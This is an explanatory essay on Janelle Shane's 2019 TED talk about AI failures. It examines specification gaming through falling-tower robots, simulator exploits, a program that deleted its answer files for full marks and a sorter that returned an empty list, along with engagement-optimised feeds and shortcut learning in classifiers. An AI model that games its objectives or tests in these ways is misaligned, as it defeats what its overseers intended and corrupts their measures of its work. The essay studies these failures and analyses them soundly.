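# Janelle Shane's TED talk "The danger of AI is weirder than you think"

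## What Janelle Shane said in the talk, and where it came from

Janelle Shane's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* (2019) is a short talk for a general audience about how artificial intelligence goes wrong. Shane, an optics researcher who also writes a humour blog about AI, gave it at the TED2019 conference in Vancouver on 18 April 2019. She argued that the AI of the day could not rebel against people as it does in films. The problem, she said, was that it would do what people asked, and people often asked for something other than what they wanted.

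The talk lasts 10 minutes and 28 seconds. TED's notes on the session, *Play* (2019), describe Shane as an "AI humorist" and list her between an improviser who narrated slides he had never seen and an inventor who builds computer interfaces into everyday objects. TED released the video on 22 October 2019. Shane announced it on her blog, AI Weirdness (2019), and included an alternative ending by GPT-2, a text generator of the time, which drifted from ice cream to food processors. A YouTube copy appeared on 13 November. Glasp's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* (2019), a machine-generated summary page, lists 2.8 million views for that copy, which excludes views on TED's own site.

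### Shane and AI Weirdness

In its description of the video, TED calls Shane an AI researcher. Two years earlier, in UC San Diego's profile *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), she said, "I'm not a neural network researcher," and gave her goal as humour. She had earned her doctorate in electrical engineering at the university. Her day job was in optics, where she developed computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain, according to New Atlas' *The wonderful weirdness of neural nets*.

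Shane did have some experience in the field, though. As an undergraduate at Michigan State University, she heard a lecture by Erik Goodman on evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by copying and varying candidate designs, keeping those that score best, and repeating the process over many generations. She later worked with Goodman on such programs and then applied them to laser pulses. She recalled in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* that the lecture's stories of technically right but useless answers had stayed with her. In one, an algorithm designed a lens system that worked very well but included a lens 50 feet thick. She told New Atlas that Goodman's lecture already contained "the spirit of my entire outlook on AI".

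The blog came later, and from a different kind of program. Shane saw a list of recipes generated by a neural network, which called for shredded bourbon and included an instruction to take a pie out of the oven when it had never been put in. She began making her own on a laptop. Scientific American dates her blogging about neural networks to 2016, and by the time of the TED talk she had produced guinea pig names, pickup lines and knitting patterns, among other things.

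She also had a serious reason for the jokes. In the introduction to her book, which Outlook Business printed as an extract, she argues that these programs are so tangled inside that their output is often one of the few clues to what they have learned. She says a program that writes bad jokes makes the same sorts of mistakes as one that sorts medical images, except that anyone can spot a joke with no punchline. The talk relies heavily on this idea, because its move from ice cream to a fatal car crash in under eight minutes works only if the comic failures and the grave ones have causes in common.

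### The ice cream flavours

Shane opened with ice cream flavours generated by a neural network. Coding students at Kealing Middle School in Austin, Texas, had collected some 1,600 existing flavours and used the network to generate new ones. Their teacher, Anita Johnson, had written to Shane in 2018 because the students were reading about Shane's experiments. Shane showed three results: Pumpkin Trash Break, Peanut Butter Slime and Strawberry Cream Disease. She then asked whether the AI was trying to kill us or trying to do as it was told.

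In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps. A flavour generator written this way might combine a list of fruits with a list of textures, and it could never print "Disease" unless somebody had typed the word in. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a goal and some material to learn from, and an automatic procedure finds settings that meet the goal. Shane explained in a radio interview, Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), that she uses "AI" to mean only machine learning, and her claims about AI make sense only with that meaning.

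A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. At the start the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The network learns from examples, called training data, which here are the list of flavours. Shane's own attempt used a network called char-rnn, which goes through the list one character at a time and assigns a probability to every character that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next character, then shifts all the numbers slightly so that the right character would have had a higher probability. After many passes through the list, the network can generate text by picking a character according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and picking another.

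The quantity that training tries to raise is the objective. For a network of this kind it is, in the standard form, the sum over every position *t* in the text of

log p(xₜ | the characters before xₜ),

where xₜ is the character that really stands at that position and p is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the text so far reads "Chocolat". A network that gives the letter "e" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 at that position, and a network that gives it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Training pushes towards the first. Nothing in the sum depends on whether anyone would want to eat the result.

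Shane and the students wanted appealing flavours, and letter prediction was a reasonable measurable proxy for that. In her post about the Kealing data, AI Weirdness (2018), Shane lists dozens of names that could pass on a shop's board, among them Cherry Chai, Lime Cardamom and Smoked Butter. She also lists Bloodie Chunk, Peanut Bat and Candied Nose. The training data did include Death by Chocolate, and she blames blood oranges for some of the gore, but "nose" appeared nowhere in the data. A network that builds words letter by letter can produce words that were not in its training data, and nothing in its objective steers it away from revolting ones. Shane wrote in AI Weirdness' *10 things artificial intelligence did in 2018* that the network caught the cadence of flavour names but did not learn that some words were off limits.

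The talk's opening is a little unfair to the software. Shane told the audience that the flavours were "not delicious, as we might have hoped", and showed three of the worst. Her blog post is more mixed. She wrote there that the students' flavours were good, and much better than those from her first try, which had suffered from a smaller dataset that she had accidentally mixed with the names of heavy metal bands.

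### Goals instead of steps

After the ice cream example, Shane turns to films, where AI usually goes wrong because the machine has acquired its own goals and stopped obeying. Real AI, she says in Amara's transcript of the talk, is "not nearly smart enough for that". She estimates that it has about the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee. It can identify a pedestrian in a photograph, but it has no concept of a pedestrian beyond a collection of lines and textures.

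The earthworm comparison is about size. New Atlas explains that the networks Shane trained had about as many artificial neurons as a worm has real ones, and that the largest networks of the time came closer to a honeybee. The comparison is rough, because an artificial neuron does only very simple arithmetic and is far less complex than a living one, while an artificial network can devote all of its capacity to a single task. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do. When asked on Science Friday about machines that surpass people and take over, Shane sided with the researchers who expected nothing of the kind in our lifetimes. In the talk itself, she sets rebellion aside on the grounds that the systems of 2019 were too simple for it, but she gives no reason to think that a much more capable system would be safe.

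Shane's central point is that because people give an AI a goal and leave the method open, it may reach the goal in a way nobody had in mind. In her example, a program has to assemble robot parts into something that gets from point A to point B, and it builds a tower that falls over and lands on B. The danger, she concludes, is that AI will "do exactly what we ask it to do", so the skill lies in setting up the problem so that what is asked matches what is wanted. At the end of the talk, she describes this as an old problem of communication and says people have to learn what AI can and cannot do, and phrase their requests accordingly.

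Shane describes the search for a method as trial and error, which is a fair simplification for a ten-minute talk, but the procedure differs between her examples. The ice cream network is given the correct next letter after every guess. In reinforcement learning, there is no correct answer to compare with. The program tries something and receives a number as its reward, and training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. A walking robot might earn reward for each metre it covers. An evolutionary algorithm would instead build a population of robots, measure how far each one gets, and breed from the best. The fitness function, the number that determines which designs survive, plays the same part as the reward. Both are objectives in the sense above.

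Researchers call what the falling tower does specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing the intended task. AI laboratories often call it reward hacking. Shane gave Gizmodo the example of a program meant to eliminate sorting errors that deleted the list. In a related failure, shortcut learning, the system relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but is not what makes the answer right. Science Friday's example is a network that seems to recognise sheep but has learned what a grassy hillside looks like.

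### The book and its five principles

Voracious published Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* on 5 November 2019, two weeks after the video came out. The book is a 272-page introduction to AI that takes its title from one of her network's pickup lines. She had been working on it for two years, and it includes several of the drawings from the talk. Its introduction sets out five "Principles of AI Weirdness", all of which appear in the talk, though she never lists them there.

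| Principle in the book | Where the talk uses it |
|---|---|
| The danger is that AI is not smart enough, rather than too smart | Only in part: Shane says that AI is not smart enough to rebel |
| AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm | Near the start, and again at the end |
| AI does not really understand the problem people want it to solve | The pedestrian, and the closing remarks on communication |
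| AI will do exactly what people tell it to, or try its best | The central claim |
| AI will take the path of least resistance | Never stated, but the falling tower is an instance |

The book's leading principle and the talk's central claim give different explanations of what is wrong with AI, and TED has used both. It summarized Shane's big idea in its April session notes as AI being "not smart enough", but wrote in its October description of the video that the danger is AI doing exactly what we ask. The difference matters because better systems should fix a lack of intelligence, but may simply find the loophole in a faulty request faster.

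An agent doesn't have to be stupid to take a loophole, and Shane took one herself in Vancouver that same week. She had entered a robot-building workshop run by Simone Giertz, an inventor of deliberately useless machines. Each team had about an hour, four weak motors and a pile of craft supplies to get a robot across one metre of carpet. Shane understood what Giertz had in mind, but the rules as written made falling over the easiest way to win, so her team built a tower and programmed it to topple onto the finish line. Giertz saw this and questioned whether it was legal. New Atlas reports that Shane won, but Shane wrote on AI Weirdness (2019) that the tower missed the line by an inch and a robot with foam flippers won.

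Reviewers liked the book. Physics World (2020) called it a "deft, informative and often screamingly funny primer" and recommended it to physicists, who were routinely using machine learning. New Atlas also thought it an excellent primer. Neither disputed the comparison of algorithms' intelligence to a worm's, and Physics World repeated it as a plain description. There is little evidence of how the talk was received beyond its number of views.

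### Two groups of examples

Besides the ice cream, Shane gives nine examples in her ten-minute talk. In five of them, somebody stated the goal badly: the falling tower, a robot that grew enormous legs, simulated runners that somersaulted, programs that exploited errors in their simulations, and the recommendation systems of Facebook and YouTube, whose goal was clicks and views. In the other four, as with the ice cream, the training data taught the wrong thing: the paint names, a network that identified a fish by human fingers, a Tesla that failed to brake for a truck, and Amazon's résumé sorter.

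Shane does not separate problems caused by badly stated goals from those caused by training data. She says the tower "technically" solved the problem, and she says of the résumé sorter that "technically, it did what they asked it to do". Her own history may partly explain this. She first heard stories about badly stated goals from Goodman, and the talk's lessons about training data are the same as those on her blog.

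## Walking robots and video recommenders: meeting the stated goal without doing the task

A search has only its score to go on. Let x stand for a candidate design, M(x) for the score that the design receives, and V(x) for its value to the people who set up the search. The search tries many designs and returns the one with the largest M. The people wanted the one with the largest V, and what they lose is

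V(best design by V) − V(best design by M).

The loss can be zero even if M is crude. For example, distance covered is a good enough score for a walking robot as long as the design that covers the most ground also walks. M fails when it omits a requirement people took for granted and the search can reach a design that scores well without meeting it. People don't think to add "must still be moving at the end" to a walking test because every walker they have seen would pass.

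Suppose, for example, that M is a robot's average speed over a ten-second trial, measured at its centre. A decent walker covers 2 metres and scores 0.2 metres per second. A rigid tower 10 metres tall has its centre 5 metres up. When it topples, its centre comes to rest about 5 metres away, so it scores 0.5 even though it never moves again. Any tower taller than 4 metres beats the walker. Each extra metre of height immediately adds 0.05 to the score, while a leg adds little until something can control it. This helps to explain why a search may reach the tower first.

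| Scoring rule | 10-metre tower | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed over 10 seconds | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Average speed over 100 seconds | 0.05 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Let the robot settle, then time 10 seconds | 0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The trick still works in the longer trial, but it needs a taller tower, since one of 40 metres would travel as far as the walker. Letting the robot settle before timing starts is a better fix, because a tower of any height will already have fallen and the walker won't be penalised.

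### Falling towers

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, met this problem in 1994. He was evolving the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, and he scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, and some that turned the fall into a somersault to get further. To prevent this, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle power until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began scoring. When he later had creatures compete for a cube, he also made the taller ones start further back.

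Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include the story of Sims's failed first attempts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts and chose 32 anecdotes from the replies. Until then, most such stories had circulated by word of mouth. Shane retold her favourites on AI Weirdness in April 2018, a year before the talk, starting with the falling tower.

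Peter Krcah's jumping creatures, also in both the collection and the post, show that fixing the score once may not be enough. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. So he changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the next creatures, which had a heavy head on a long thin pole, scored almost ten times better. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

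Shane says in the talk that AI "tends to" solve the walking problem with a tower, and she wrote on her blog that it does pretty much the same thing every time. The collection cannot show how often this happens, because its organizers picked the stories for being surprising. They do think that the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. They have long experience of these programs, but nobody in the collection counted the searches that went as planned.

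The origin of the talk's somersaulting runners is less clear, because Shane names no researcher and Amara's transcript does not identify the clip. She says nobody had told the AI to face forward or not to use its arms, so the figures were probably humanoid rather than Sims's blocks, although some of his towers somersaulted too.

The tower that Shane's team built in Simone Giertz's workshop is a similar case. It was made of cable wrap stuffed with pipe cleaners and stiffened with popsicle sticks, and it fell within half a second of the start. As Shane explained on AI Weirdness (2019), the rules did not require every part of the robot to cross the line. Such a rule would have excluded her tower, whose base stayed behind, but would still have allowed a somersault.

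### David Ha's two-legged walker

The robot with enormous legs comes from an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018), written while Ha was at Google Brain. The simulated robot carries a fixed load on two legs over random terrain, and the hard version of the course adds obstacles, slopes and pits. Training normally adjusts only the robot's controller, but Ha let it also adjust the length and width of the four leg parts.

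His method kept a bell curve for every adjustable number in the controller and the legs. In each generation, the program drew 192 complete robots from these curves and ran each of them 16 times. It then shifted the curves towards the numbers used by the robots that had earned more reward, whether the reward came from better walking or from a body that made the task easier.

The robot with adjustable legs solved the hard course in under 1,400 generations of training, or about 12 hours, while the robot with the original body took 4,600 generations and 40 hours. After training, the adjustable robot averaged 335 points over 100 trials and the fixed-body robot averaged 313. Those figures come from a single run that Ha chose as representative. Over ten runs of each version, the adjustable robots still scored higher on average, 326 to 300, though one scored only 292.

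Ha kept every leg dimension within 75% of its original value, so a leg part could shrink to a quarter of its length or grow to 1.75 times its length. When he removed the limits, training tended to produce longer rear legs so that the robot could tumble further down the course. With another way of scaling the legs, it produced an extremely tall robot that fell over and landed at the exit, which is the failure Shane showed. She exaggerated when she told the audience that Ha had needed "very, very strict limits", since fairly loose ones were enough to exclude absurd legs.

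Ha also tried adding a missing preference, for using less material, to the score. He multiplied the robot's reward by a factor that grew as its legs shrank. On the hard course, this produced legs with 27% of the original area and a score of 312, about the same as the original body's. Neither remedy is purely technical, because what counts as a good design depends on who is asking. Ha points out that a freer search might find a body that easily outperforms any two-legged walker, but it would be little use to a game designer whose story calls for two legs. He thanks Shane, among others, for her feedback on the work.

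### Errors in the simulated world

Shane's next examples, which she calls hacking the Matrix, come instead from errors in the physics of the simulator that computes the score, though the score itself may be well chosen.

The programs that harvested "math errors" for energy were Sims's swimmers. A simulator moves forward in small jumps of time. Euler's method, the simplest way of doing so, assumes that speed and force stay constant until the next jump. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

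1 + ω²h²,

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of bouncing in radians per second. A real spring gains no energy at all. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that bounces five times a second gains about 10%. Fast twitching therefore pays, and Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Shane's 2018 post blames rounding errors, but the fault lies in the method and would remain if the computer never rounded anything. Sims replaced it with a more accurate one.

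The robots that moved by "glitching repeatedly into the floor" were soft-bodied creatures evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues. To save computing time, their simulator used shorter time steps for creatures with many cells and longer steps for creatures with few. The creatures evolved to have only a handful of cells, which made the steps so long that the bottom cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and repeated pushes made the creature vibrate across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

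M is high and V is low, as with a badly chosen score, but the people running the search will look for the fault in a different place. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and he got near-perfect results suspiciously early. He found that very large forces overflowed the computer's storage for the number and sometimes registered as zero, so a landing that would have killed the pilot got a perfect score for low force.

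Shane's post tells several more of these stories, and her wording can make the programs sound craftier than they were. In her version, an algorithm that had to match some correct answers "found where the answers were stored and deleted them". Lehman and colleagues report that one program in an evolving population deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so all the other programs also got perfect scores. The sorting program that Shane says deleted its list came from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. The researchers' tests checked only that the output was in order, so an empty list passed. When another team limited how much processor time the programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

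In a class at the University of Texas in 1997, an evolved player won at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board by placing its first piece so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board. The collection also includes a lens more than 20 metres thick, which may be the 50-foot lens from the lecture Shane heard as a student.

### What the recommenders were maximizing

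Late in the talk, Shane says that the recommendation systems on Facebook and YouTube are "optimized to increase the number of clicks and views", and that one way they have found to do this is to recommend conspiracy theories or bigotry.

Platforms do need some number to rank posts by. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts Twitter's output at about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The company wants to keep its users entertained, but it needs something more specific to choose the next post, such as a prediction of what the user will click on.

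By 2019, though, "clicks and views" was an outdated description. YouTube had announced in 2012 that it was moving from views to watch time, because a misleading thumbnail can attract a view as easily as a good video can. Facebook had announced in January 2018 that it would favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. Shane's broader point still holds, because watch time and comments are also proxies, and someone may watch for an hour and regret it.

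It is harder to establish whether the proxy leads to extreme material, because a person's viewing history mixes what they wanted with what the site offered. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took the real histories of 125 users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the real user had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar. Repeated runs produced 1,304 viewing sequences.

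On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a further experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

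This is evidence against the talk as a description of YouTube in the early 2020s, but it can't show whether Shane was right in April 2019. YouTube changed its system that year and claimed to have cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the old version. The study also scored channels by political leaning, which is a poor measure of whether they promote conspiracy theories or bigotry. And the real users chose their videos on a site that was already making recommendations, so their histories partly reflect those recommendations as well as their own preferences.

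### Engagement and what users say they want

The evidence from Twitter, now X, supports Shane's argument more strongly. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected two sets of posts for each. One set contained the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for two minutes. Users read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

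This comes close to measuring M and V side by side. The differences are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers varied in the chronological set. Compared with that set, Twitter's selection expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and it left readers thinking worse of those opponents (0.17 SD). Yet readers liked Twitter's selection very slightly better overall (0.06 SD), so engagement was a tolerable proxy for their preferences across the whole feed. It was a bad proxy for political posts, the only ones for which they preferred the chronological set (by 0.18 SD).

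Asking people what they want also has problems. When the researchers re-ranked the posts in each user's feed by the user's answers, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the new ranking dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility in the posts towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might do better.

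It is also unclear whether any of this changes people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not detect a slower effect, in which a ranking encourages people to write angrier posts.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the gap might arise. In autumn 2024, it compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds, using a list of 19 values such as caring and tradition. It measured the match for each person with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. The accounts people followed matched their values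 moderately well (0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm favoured from those accounts ran slightly against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies are probably the cause. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. For example, a pleasant post might have a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while an infuriating one has chances of 2% and 1%. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, the pleasant post scores 0.127 and the infuriating one 0.29. When the user replies to argue with the infuriating post, the system shows them more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation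 fits their data, but they have not tested it directly. Their records of what people did after installing the software cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies.

If they are right, this is the same problem as the falling tower, with a reply as the measure instead of ground speed. One large difference is that Sims both wrote the score and wanted the result, so he had every reason to close the loophole, while a social media company sets the objective and its users live with the outcome. A company that sells advertising gains from longer visits, so a feed that lengthens them may be doing what the company wanted. Shane's account of the problem as one of communication between people and AI does not cover that case.

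However, the two interests may not be far apart. Many platforms already use survey answers in their rankings, although engagement still carries the most weight, partly because users answer few surveys. Some platforms have found that the surveys help them keep users. In an experiment on Twitter that Milli and colleagues cite, moving hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce likes and shares.

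## Paint names, a fish, a truck and résumés: learning the wrong lesson from examples

About halfway through the talk, Shane turns from incomplete scoring rules, like the one that rewarded a falling tower, to systems that learn the wrong thing from examples. In Amara's transcript, she says people often accidentally tell AI to do the wrong thing "through the data". Such a system can go wrong even when its scoring rule is sound, because the rule rewards any pattern that predicts the examples, including patterns nobody had in mind.

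### Paint names

Shane ran the paint experiment in May 2017. In her AI Weirdness post *New paint colors invented by neural network*, she describes giving a network about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams colours, each with its name and three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The program was char-rnn, which also produced her ice cream flavours. It had two layers of 512 artificial neurons and went through the list 50 times.

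As with the flavours, training only taught the network to predict the next letter of each real paint name. "Turdly", one of the names in the talk, begins like "turquoise" and ends in "-ly", like many English words.

The network soon produced valid colour numbers, which follow a rigid pattern, but its names improved more slowly. Shane told Digital Trends that the list rarely used a word twice, so the network had few recurring patterns to learn. The names also relied on associations with things outside the list.

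Shane told her TED audience that the network had technically done what she asked. In a follow-up post on AI Weirdness, she partly blamed her own settings. She had set the network's "temperature", which controls how often it picks an unlikely letter, too high, and lowering it slightly gave better names. The program raises each letter's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three letters have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

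More data improved the names further. A reader compiled a larger list, all in lower case, that included other paint companies' colours and a big online survey. After training on it, the network produced names that nearly all plausibly matched their colours. The objective hadn't changed, so it alone cannot explain the earlier bad names. By 2022 Shane had the opposite problem, because GPT-3, a much larger network trained on internet text, answered a list of paint colours with real ones or slight variations. She reported on AI Weirdness (2022) that she had to feed it the old network's garbled names to get anything funny.

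### A fish with fingers

Shane does not name the researchers behind the fish example in the talk, but on AI Weirdness (2020) she places them at the University of Tübingen. This fits Brendel and Bethge, who worked there and reported the same finding in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). They built their network, BagNet, to choose among all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and the tench is only one of those classes.

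BagNet scores small patches of a photo, each 33 by 33 pixels or about 2% of the picture, for how strongly they suggest each class. It then averages the scores over all the patches, ignoring where each patch was. The right class was still among its top five predictions for 87.6% of pictures it had not trained on. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, which matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

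Because the final score is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches had counted most. For the tench, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet also recognized book jackets mainly by the text on them, so it confused them with printed T-shirts, and it often treated typewriter keys as evidence of a handheld computer.

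The training objective for a classifier is much like the one for paint names. It is the average, over all the training pictures, of

log p(correct label | picture).

Fingers count toward this score just as fins do, and they can hinder the network from learning about fins. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, the push to find more evidence for that label is proportional to 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.001, so the push is almost at full strength. Once fingers have raised p to 0.95, the push is a twentieth of full strength.

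Suppose 90% of the tench photos in a collection show fingers, but only 5% of tench photos from an underwater camera do. Suppose also that a network could recognize the fish's shape 85% of the time in either set.

| What the network relies on | Tench found in anglers' photos | Tench found in underwater photos |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 90% | 5% |
| The fish's shape | 85% | 85% |

A model trained on anglers' photos can identify the fish by detecting the fingers holding it. This also works on other photos from the same collection, so the usual test on unseen pictures will not reveal the mistake.

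Shane leaves out that BagNet could see only patches, each covering 2% of a photo, so it could not learn the whole outline of a fish that filled much of the picture. Brendel and Bethge also examined ordinary networks and found that VGG-16, an older design, behaved much like BagNet. When they scrambled the layout of pictures but kept the local detail, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures far harder. Deeper networks depended less on small details. When the researchers masked the 100 small squares that mattered most to BagNet, about 13% of each picture, the average probability that each network still gave its leading class was 0.19 for VGG-16 and 0.39 for the deeper ResNet-152.

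None of those comparisons is specific to the tench. But Shane's 2020 post has some evidence that the fingers were not just a product of BagNet's design. BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, was not restricted to patches as BagNet was, and its tench images showed people holding green speckled shapes with lots of pink fingers.

### Shortcuts in newer image models

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes a widely cited claim that image networks rely mainly on texture. It found that they rely heavily on local shapes instead, and that modern training methods considerably reduce this reliance.

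Models that combine vision with language still take shortcuts. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed five of these models photos of an object and asked whether the object was there. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues, or things that often appear alongside it. A separate program found the photos in which each cue was most and least evident, and the researchers compared how often the models recognized the object in the two groups. On a collection of everyday photos, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects with their strongest cue present and 67.6% without it.

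The tench was among the objects tested. Llama 3.2 recognized it 22 percentage points more often when the picture included reeds, and LLaVA 1.6 recognized it 18 points more often when there was a fishing rod. For Qwen-3.5-9B, a model from 2026, the strongest cue was a dock, with a gap of 8.7 points. These numbers are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the largest gap among many candidates. A photo without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, and all five models are small by 2026 standards. Still, telling the models about the misleading cues did not help much.

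A study of underwater cameras shows that how pictures are grouped can depend heavily on the network and its training. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) examined how two networks internally grouped 250 pictures from five habitats, some with fish and some without. It scored the groupings from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter and better-separated groups. ResNet-50, an older network, grouped the pictures much more by habitat (0.62) than by whether they contained a fish (0.17). An adapted version of the newer DINOv2 did the reverse (0.26 for habitat and 0.66 for fish). The groupings don't prove what either network based its answers on, but a network that mostly distinguishes places is likely to struggle somewhere new.

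### Amazon's résumé sorter

Amazon's tool became public through a Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. Amazon had been working since 2014 on programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training résumés spanned ten years and came mostly from men.

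By 2015 Amazon had realized that its models were not rating men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Shane's examples, a women's soccer team and the Society of Women Engineers, are her own. She also says that Amazon trained the system on résumés of people it had hired, whereas Dastin describes résumés submitted to the company. That difference affects what the models could have learned. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" then doesn't help predict who gets hired, so nothing in the data would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalize it. If the company hires only 5% of the women, the word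 predicts rejection. But a model trained only on the successful résumés, which scores new ones by their similarity to these, might penalize "women's" simply because it is rare, even if the company had hired men and women at the same rate.

Dastin does not report which method Amazon used, so Shane's explanation that the AI copied something it had seen people do is plausible but not established.

Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Removing "women's", for example, does not change how the models treat "executed". The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 after executives lost hope in the project. Shane leaves this out and says Amazon gave up when it discovered the discrimination.

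Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at them but had never relied on the rankings alone.

### The truck in Florida

The most serious example in the talk is also the least accurate. Shane says someone was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on city streets when a truck drove out in front of the car. She says the AI had learned to recognize trucks from behind, as they appear on a highway, and apparently mistook the side of this one for a road sign.

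The crash killed Joshua Brown near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives a full account. The road was a rural four-lane divided highway with a speed limit of 65 mph, and the car was doing 74. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path, and the car went under the trailer. Shane was still right that Brown was using Autopilot on an unsuitable road. Side roads and driveways joined this highway directly, and Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for highways with controlled access.

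The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car driver to stop watching the road for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Shane leaves all this out, which makes the crash sound like a failure of image recognition alone.

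Her point about training data does have support. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the camera's chip relied on a large set of pictures of vehicles from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree.

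This was a known limit of the technology. After the crash became public, Mobileye, which made the chip, told Electrek that current emergency braking was for rear-end collisions, and that from 2018 its systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and found that none of their braking systems up to the 2016 models were meant to handle crossing traffic. It found no defect in Tesla's system. NTSB concluded that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

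The road sign detail comes from a tweet that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted on 30 June 2016. He wrote that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid braking for no reason. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death* includes the tweet, which later disappeared from Twitter, according to Associated Press' *Tesla working on Autopilot radar changes after crash* (2016). Tesla gave Electrek a similar explanation and added that the trailer's high white side had contributed.

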